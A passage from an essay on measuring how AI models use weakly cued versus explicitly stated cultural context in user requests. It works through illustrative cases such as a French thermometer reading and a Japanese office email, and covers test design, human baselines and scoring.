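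The choice between them depends on *e*. Herlihy and colleagues estimate that 23% of messages are severely underspecified. If *e* were accordingly 77%, A would score higher, by 80 to 78. But that estimate probably misses many requests that leave out only the culture.

A's 30 may be an average of very different results. Suppose a fifth of the users who leave their context unstated want what A does by default, and A scores 95 for them. Its average score for the other four fifths must then be about 14, since 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 14 is roughly 30. The people who chose A for their company might all belong to the satisfied fifth and never see the problem.

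A cue profile can show more than these two scores. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, measures each task in three conditions. The model receives no help with the steps that the task depends on, or it receives the correct results of those steps, or it receives false ones. The paper calls the three scores natural, intrinsic and resilience capability:

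capability in condition *a* = P(success | the researchers set the earlier steps to *a*)

In Antoine's case, the earlier step is working out that he is French. Giving the model only his name and phone number would test natural capability, and adding "the user is from France" would test intrinsic capability. The difference between the two scores is close to the explicit-implicit gap.

Adding the incorrect statement "the user is from the United States" would test resilience. Assistants will encounter such errors because a saved setting can go out of date when someone moves. An assistant that accepts every stated fact would do very well with correct information but badly with an old setting, even if the rest of the conversation contradicted that setting. But a low resilience score isn't always a fault. If Antoine himself says he now lives in Ohio, the assistant should believe him over his phone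 number.

### Does an explicit prompt prove the ability?

A's developer could object that the score of 95 proves A has the ability, even if users don't know how to trigger it, and that the rest is interface design. If the developer added a form asking for the user's country, A would beat B.

A correct response is not evidence of a capability if the prompt contains the answer. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's correct answer doesn't show that it can add. Tenzer and colleagues' fullest prompt, which told GPT-4.5 to use job titles, comes close to this. "I live in France" reveals less, but the model still doesn't have to infer a French context from the name "Antoine".

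Harding and Sharadin's distinction between a query and a prompting strategy allows a more exact test of the objection. A query is the particular problem to solve, and a prompting strategy is a procedure for turning any such problem into text for the model. "Is the following review positive or negative?" works as a strategy because an evaluator can put it before every film review. Likewise, a developer can put "work out where the user is from before answering" before every conversation. If that instruction closes the gap, the model already had the ability and the objection succeeds. But a developer can't add "the user is French" to the right conversations without first knowing which users are French, so adding it does part of the task for the model.

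The objection therefore holds for the larger models in CAPRI, which nearly closed the gap when given a general instruction to infer the user's background before answering. It remains unsettled for assistant A, which scored 30 and may either lack the ability or have it and not use it. Rerunning the weak-cue items with a general instruction would help to show which. If A's score rose to 90, its developer could fix most of the problem quickly by adding that instruction.

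An explicit prompt also reveals little about how often a model will do something unprompted. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) examined "non-causal" solutions, such as supernatural ones, in stories and problem-solving tasks. When the researchers explicitly asked for such solutions, three models produced them in 80% to 87% of 90 trials. The researchers use this result only to check that the models can produce such solutions, and they warn that the method is a limited general measure of capability.

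A model also shouldn't always do what it can do. An assistant that can write a very humble Japanese email is right not to write one for a user whose supervisor is an informal Ohioan. A low ordinary-use score is a fault only if the request gave the model some reason to act differently.

### Does the capability belong to the model or the product?

An assistant combines a language model with other components. Its developer usually adds a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's first message) and may add stored memories, content filters and tools such as a location lookup. Harding and Sharadin count all of these additions as background conditions. For them, the model is only the core function that takes in text and scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

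They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and they suggest a rule for drawing it. If evaluators hold a feature fixed in every test, it makes sense to treat it as part of what they are testing. The right boundary then depends on who needs the result. People who use an assistant's app get its system prompt every time, so for them the prompt is part of the assistant. A programmer who builds something else on the same model may have to write a new prompt. The explicit-implicit gap could be small in the app and large in the programmer's product, and both results would be correct.

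What success shows also depends on what the addition gives the model.

| What closes the gap | What it adds | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| A general instruction to consider the user's background | No information about this user | The model can infer the context and act on it |
| More reasoning before the answer | Time and computation | The same, at a higher cost |
| A stored memory, such as "I live in Lyon" | A fact the user once stated | The model can act on a stated fact, and the product can supply it |
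| A location lookup | The user's present location | The same, provided that the user allows the lookup |

Only the first two rows are evidence that the model can handle weak cues. The last two describe designs that make a weak cue explicit. This is often better for questions about things like emergency numbers, but reporting the result as a gain in the model's cultural understanding would be misleading.

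The invented assistants show how much such a feature has to achieve. Suppose A's developer adds a saved description of the user's background, and that it works as well as an explicit prompt whenever a user has filled it in. If the feature covers a share *s* of the 80% of requests that had been implicit, the explicit share becomes:

*e* = 0.2 + 0.8*s*

If B gets the same feature, A catches up only when *e* reaches 0.73. That requires an *s* of about 0.66, which means the saved description must cover about two thirds of the requests that had lacked context. A developer who tests the feature only on staff who have all filled in the form will see it work perfectly, but won't learn how well it works for users who haven't.

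Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do by using it, and the two differed widely in Bean and colleagues' medical trial. Showing that a model recognises an illness therefore does not entitle a company to claim that customers using the model will recognise it.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' own guidelines weaken the argument that inferring context is someone else's job. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider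 context carefully", explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. OpenAI also added a default that models follow relevant social norms, which requires them to know whose norms are relevant.

The aim has a precedent. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask when appropriate. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

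OpenAI also sets limits on inference. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company criticises both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". By Mowshowitz's summary, a model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possibilities where it can. An answer with one medicine schedule for people who are fasting and another for people who aren't would follow that advice.

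Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The user mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation, and ChatGPT should leave it out of the message. An assistant can rightly use a cue that it should not mention, particularly when someone else will read the result. If an assistant has assumed that Grace's office follows Japanese conventions, it should tell Grace but leave the assumption out of the email to Mr Satō.

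According to Mowshowitz, the new guidance also favours working context into an answer silently or naturally where possible. This is hard to reconcile with Kantharuban and colleagues' call for disclosure, at least when the assistant has guessed that context from a weak cue.

Anthropic takes a similar position on unstated needs in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect "background desiderata", which are standards an answer should meet although the user hasn't stated them and might not think to mention them even if asked. A courteous opening is such a standard for the office worker in Osaka who has never thought of it as a convention.

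Guidelines describe what developers want, which may differ from what their models do. *OpenAIs Modell Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". When OpenAI measured compliance with an earlier version, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. That overall figure also covers honesty and high-risk situations, among other things, so a model could score well and still use context badly. But if a developer publicly asks its models to infer unstated preferences, it is fair for evaluators to test whether they do.

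### Tasks that are easy to check

Strong results elsewhere do not necessarily mean that the remaining gap will soon close. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge rapid progress on tasks whose success is easy to verify, but see a "growing chasm" between those and open-ended tasks. Among verifiable tasks, the strongest models have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, in many cases with proofs that a computer can check. As evidence of the chasm, Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents.

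This result comes from the first round of a project, with repeats planned on newer models, and it concerns long research tasks. A question about a thermometer reading is neither long nor open-ended. Whether a request states its context is separate from whether its answer is easy to check, and cultural tasks occur in all four combinations.

| | Answer easy to check | Answer hard to check |
|---|---|---|
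| **Context stated** | "I'm in France. What does this thermometer read?" | "Write to my Japanese department head, following Japanese etiquette" |
| **Context implied** | Antoine's question about the thermometer | Grace's request for help with an email to Mr Satō |

Mathematical proofs belong in the top left cell, since the statement of a theorem contains everything needed to judge a proof. A model's success at proofs is weak evidence about how it performs in the other three cells. Antoine's question shows that a model can struggle with implied context even when checking the answer is trivial, so Kapoor and colleagues' distinction can't explain the whole gap.

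However, it may predict which part of the gap will close first. Developers can train a model on thousands of conversations like Antoine's and score every answer automatically by checking whether it is in Celsius. To score an email to Mr Satō, they need the opinions of people who know offices like his, and those people may disagree.

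## How to test behaviour under both explicit and weak cues

The simplest way to compare the two conditions is to send a model the same request several times, changing only one sentence. The email asking for two more days on a report suits this test because it is short and people who know Japanese offices can judge whether it would be well received there.

### One request in four versions

Every version is in English and begins "Help me write an email asking my department head for two more days on the sales report." Only the last sentence varies.

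| Version | Last sentence | What the email should do |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "He still has to sign it." | Follow any ordinary office style |
| Weakly cued | "He still has to put his *hanko* on it." | Follow Japanese conventions |
| Explicit | "We work for a Japanese company in Osaka." | Follow Japanese conventions |
| Decoy | "He's off to Japan on holiday soon." | Ignore Japan |

A *hanko* is a personal seal that people in Japan use much like a signature, so the word suggests a Japanese office without naming the country. The decoy names Japan, but someone who goes there on holiday presumably works elsewhere. Without a decoy, a model could score well by writing a humble email whenever anything Japanese came up. Another decoy would keep the *hanko* but add that everyone in the office uses first names, since what a user says about their own office should outweigh a general convention.

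Keeping every version in English also leaves language skill out of the gap, unlike in Veselovsky and colleagues' comparison.

The neutral version also has a last sentence, because extra detail can change a response whatever the detail is about. Billmyer and Varghese (2000), in *Investigating instrument-based pragmatic variability*, asked native and non-native speakers of English to write requests in response to prompts, some of which included added social and contextual information. Both groups wrote longer and more elaborate requests when given more information, but their request strategies didn't change. If models react similarly, an evaluator who compared the *hanko* prompt with a shorter one could mistake a longer email for a more Japanese one.

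A version that says "write it the way a Japanese employee would" is also worth running, as a separate test of following instructions.

### Can people act on the cue?

An evaluator can fairly mark a model down for ignoring the *hanko* only if people who know Japanese offices would have noticed it. The evaluator could show the weakly cued request to 30 such people and ask where the office is. But that question is a hint, so a second group should write the email without being asked it, much as people played the chatbot in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. If this group writes much the same emails after the *hanko* sentence as others write after an explicit cue, the *hanko* is a strong enough cue for people to act on. If most of them ignore it, the evaluator needs a different cue.

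The writers should be people who have worked in both Japanese and American offices, so that they don't write a Japanese email just out of habit. Each writer should see only one version, because anyone who sees two can guess what the test is about.

### What people write and what they say

Linguists call this method a discourse completion test. People read a description of a situation and write what they would say. Much of cross-cultural pragmatics relies on these tests, but linguists have long disagreed about how closely the answers resemble natural talk.

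Morrison and Holmes (2003), in *Eliciting Refusals*, compared how six young women in New Zealand refused offers and invitations in three settings, at least a week apart. First, Morrison, a friend of theirs, recorded a chat in which she offered them food and drink until they refused, and suggested they run a half-marathon with her. The women later refused similar offers and invitations in a role play and then in a written test. The researchers counted the strategies in each refusal, such as a plain "no", an excuse or a joke.

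| Average strategies per refusal | Conversation | Role play | Written test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of food or drink | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Invitation | 5.2 | 5 | 2.5 |

In conversation, the women turned down a drink in a few words but worked hard to get out of the half-marathon, with one asking, "can you do a walking one". In the written test, they used the same number of strategies for both, so their answers didn't show that one refusal was more awkward than the other. The sample is tiny, and the invitation was to a different activity each time, so the exact figures don't mean much.

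Turnbull (2001), in *An appraisal of pragmatic elicitation techniques for the social psychological study of talk*, found a similar problem with rank. As he expected, people were more careful of the other person's face when refusing someone of high status, but only in role plays and in an experiment in which a researcher phoned them with a request. Written and spoken discourse completion tests did not show this difference. An evaluator who relied on written answers could wrongly conclude that rank makes no difference to an email.

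*Studying compliment responses* (Golato, 2003) compared written answers with recordings of German conversation. *The Naturalized Role-play* (2022) reports that some people in the recordings ignored a compliment, but nobody did in the written answers. Expressions of thanks appeared only in the written answers. Golato concluded that written answers reflect people's accumulated experience of language and show only indirectly how they use it.

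Other linguists defend the tests for more limited purposes. Beebe and Cummings (1996), in *Natural speech act data versus written questionnaire data*, recommend combining them with natural data because the two have different strengths. According to Morrison and Holmes, Beebe and Cummings value the written answers as evidence of what people know about their culture's stereotypical responses. Economidou-Kogetsidis (2013), in *Strategies, modification and perspective in native speakers' requests*, compared written answers with real requests in telephone calls to a service. The two differed significantly in several ways but showed similar trends in directness, so she treats written answers as useful preliminary evidence.

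The defence is stronger for emails, because real emails are written too. *Pragmatic Usage in Academic Email Requests* compared 12 people's real emails with their answers to a written test. The real emails were longer, but there was no significant difference in how people gave reasons for their requests. With only 12 people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The dispute resembles the one over explicit prompts. A written test shows what people know about a norm, which may differ from what they do, and an explicit prompt shows the same about a model. In the paired test, however, the human emails are artificial because the writers have no real deadline and don't risk offending a department head, while the model is doing its ordinary job. Evaluators should therefore treat the human emails as examples of what people think is proper, and not mark the model down for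 every departure from them. They could also ask the writers for real emails of the same kind, with the names removed, and check whether they are as deferential as the test emails.

### How many emails, and who rates them?

A model may write a different email each time, so each version needs several runs. But a different scenario, such as asking for a day off or declining a meeting, usually adds more information than another run of the same one. If *S* is the number of scenarios and *R* the number of runs of each, the standard error of the average gap is:

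standard error = √(a²/*S* + b²/(*S* × *R*))

Here *a* is how much the true gap varies between scenarios, and *b* is how much the measured gap varies between runs of one scenario. If both are 0.8 points on a seven-point scale and the evaluator can collect 300 emails per version, ten scenarios with 30 runs each give a standard error of 0.26, while 60 scenarios with five runs each give 0.11.

Margins of error are too narrow if they treat conversations that share an image or a cue as independent. CAPRI's margin of about 1.6 points is what one would expect from 3,672 independent conversations, but many of its conversations share one or the other.

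People who know offices like the one in Osaka then rate how well each email would suit that office. They should judge the neutral, weakly cued and explicit emails by this same standard so that the three scores are comparable, without knowing which version produced each email or whether a person wrote it. Their scores for the human-written emails show how high a good score is. People who know American offices can rate the decoy emails. If the model asks where the office is before writing, the evaluator should answer, have people rate the resulting email, and record how often the model asked.

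An automated judge could rate thousands of emails cheaply, but CCBench's judge agreed with the human annotators less often than they agreed with each other. Evaluators should check a judge against human ratings separately for the explicit-cue and weak-cue versions. A judge that overvalues honorifics, for example, might overrate the explicit-cue emails and so exaggerate the gap between the two versions.

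### What to report

The gap alone can be very misleading. The table gives invented results for three models, with the ratings converted to a 100-point scale.

| Model | Neutral | Weakly cued | Explicit | Gap (explicit − weakly cued) | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 34 | 36 | 2 | 88 |
| Q | 45 | 72 | 88 | 16 | 84 |
| R | 50 | 86 | 88 | 2 | 52 |

P and R have the same small gap for opposite reasons. P writes much the same American email every time, so it does badly in Osaka even when the user says where the office is, and does best on the decoy. R responds to the *hanko* almost as well as to the explicit sentence, but it also writes a Japanese email to an American who is going to Japan on holiday. Q has by far the largest gap, yet it does twice as well as P for the user who mentions a *hanko*. A ratio of shifts, like Pragmatic Context Sensitivity, would be worse still, because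 it would rank P (4/6, or 0.67) above Q (27/43, or 0.63).

Evaluators also need to report the direction of any change. In the Princeton senior thesis *Prompt and Prejudice*, Rajesh (2026) placed eight models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses survey answers to locate countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression. Naming one of eight countries in the prompt often brought a model closer to that country's position, but the effect varied greatly between countries and models. A model could get closer without moving in the right direction, so Rajesh argues that movement alone is a poor measure of responsiveness.

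A change in a model's distance from a country doesn't show whether the model moved in the right direction. Suppose a model starts at (0, 0) and the country is at (4, 3), a distance of 5. If the prompt moves the model to (3, −1), the distance falls to √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, although the model gets something about the country wrong and moves the wrong way on the second axis. If the prompt moves it to (10, 7.5), the direction is exactly right, but the model overshoots so far that it produces a caricature of the country and the distance rises to 7.5.

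In an email, too, a model might correctly switch to the family name but become blunter, and a single suitability score could still rise. Evaluators can count a few features, such as forms of address and apologies, and check whether each count moved closer to the count in the human emails.

Rajesh also tested names as a weaker cue. They influenced the models' answers, but less reliably than stating the country did, and the two effects were unrelated. These results support the argument's second premise, but the thesis concerns answers about values, and a model might respond to names differently when it writes an email.

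The variation between raters matters as much as their average. An email can average 4 out of 7 because everyone finds it mediocre, or because half the raters give it 1 and half give it 7, which shows that they disagree about the norm. The two groups might work at an old manufacturer and a Tokyo start-up, in which case "Japan" is too broad a label for the convention. Recording raters' age, region and type of employer would make such a split visible. If Japanese raters differ more among themselves than Japanese and American raters differ on average, the test should describe the kind of office instead of the country.

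### Can a model write the test?

Writing 60 scenarios in four versions takes time, so evaluators may be tempted to have a model do it. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) provides some evidence of what could go wrong. The benchmark puts the same question into different contexts that change what it implies. In one part of the study, 16 people wrote 192 contexts and stated the meaning they intended in each. GPT-4o had done the same task, and other people rated both sets.

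Arai and Ren found that people tended to leave the context underspecified, while models over-specified the implied meaning. For example, a human writer and GPT-4o each had to make the question "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" into an insult. The human writer had a husband ask his wife this after a failed home-cooked meal, so he could also be trying to console her. GPT-4o had an adult child ask a parent "mockingly" after seeing a messy dining area, and gave the meaning as "This place is a mess; you can't manage the house." The adverb states the tone, and the stated meaning goes well beyond what a messy room supports.

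The two sets received similar ratings for how explicitly the context stated the speaker's intention, but people's contexts were rated more clearly ahead for how well they supported the intended meaning. The main danger in a model-written test may therefore be an answer key that people would disagree with. For example, if the key requires three apologies in an email where most people would make one, a model would be penalised for a sensible answer. In an ordinary sample of items, the human consensus matched GPT-4o's stated meaning 81% of the time, so people would have rejected about one key in five.

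A model may also make the cues too obvious. If it adds "as is customary in our very formal office" to the *hanko* sentence, the item is no longer weakly cued and the measured gap will be too small. Invented conversations also contain only the context their author thought to include. It would be better to start with real requests that users have agreed to share, and have people who know the culture add the cue. Models could still suggest scenarios, since raters judged GPT-4o's contexts more novel than people's in 37% of comparisons and less novel in 22%, with no clear preference in the rest. The study covers only English and mostly Anglophone norms, so models' scenarios about Japanese offices could be better or worse.

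### Results that change with the question format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only how they presented the answers, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. This threshold is rather low, because national averages differ less than individual people do, but it is the relevant one for judging which country a model resembles.

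The number of options can matter even more. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues found a similar hierarchy on a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The preferences may still be real, because the model may have learned to choose the neutral option whenever a question looks sensitive. A study that used only one of the two scales would have missed this difference.

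They also told models to answer as people from a particular country would. On average, even with optimised prompts, the models' answers differed from people's answers almost twice as much as different countries' answers differed from each other. An explicit prompt is therefore not always a good upper bound, and some real models may be more like P than Q.

An open-ended request such as the deadline email avoids the problem of answer options, but formatting can still distort the score. Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, tested whether Cohere's Command R+ could tell if an indirect reply meant yes or no. With three prompts that began "Finish the following text", it scored about 1%. Adding "with yes or no" raised the score to about 79%. The first score was so low because the model's responses hardly ever contained a "yes" or "no" for the scoring program to find.

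Korde and Resnik suggest having a model continue a conversation instead of asking it what a remark means. The deadline email works similarly, since raters can see whether the model took the *hanko* into account without asking it to explain the word.

Khan and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their methods before they see any results. For the paired test, this would mean fixing the prompts, the number of runs, the rating scale and the formula for the gap in advance. Repeating the test with a reworded request and a different rating scale would also help. If Q beats P only with the original wording, the result reflects the prompt more than a general difference between the models.

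### Items that are too ambiguous to score

Weak cues could leave too much open for anyone to mark the answers, for two reasons. The user's situation may be unclear, which the check with human writers is meant to detect. Or people may understand the situation but disagree about the best reply, and sorting the items deals with this disagreement.

| Kind of item | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
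| It has a factual answer | "I'm outside the Gare de Lyon. What number do I call for an ambulance?" | Right or wrong, accepting both 15 and 112 |
| People broadly agree | How to address a department head who uses a *hanko* | By whether raters find the reply suitable |
| Neither | How many times to apologise for a two-day delay | No mark, but compare the range of replies with people's |

"Broadly agree" needs a definition. Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of five people chose the same meaning from five options. If everyone guessed at random, an item would pass about 3% of the time. The same rule would be much too lenient for a choice between two emails, because at least four of five people would pick the same one by chance 37.5% of the time. Requiring 16 of 20 people to agree would lower that chance to about 1%.

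Items of the third kind are still useful. If Japanese employees apologise anywhere from zero to three times in an email and the model always apologises three times, no single email is wrong, but the model's emails reflect only a narrow part of how these employees write. These items also show where an assistant might do better to offer alternatives or ask the user.

Excluding items that have neither a factual answer nor broad agreement may leave only the easy ones, so a good final score alone is weak evidence of how a model handles the cases in which culture is hardest to read. Evaluators can address this by also reporting how many of the items they wrote fell into each class. If they excluded 40 of 100 items, the scores cover only the other 60, and a company shouldn't advertise them as a measure of how its assistant handles culture in general.
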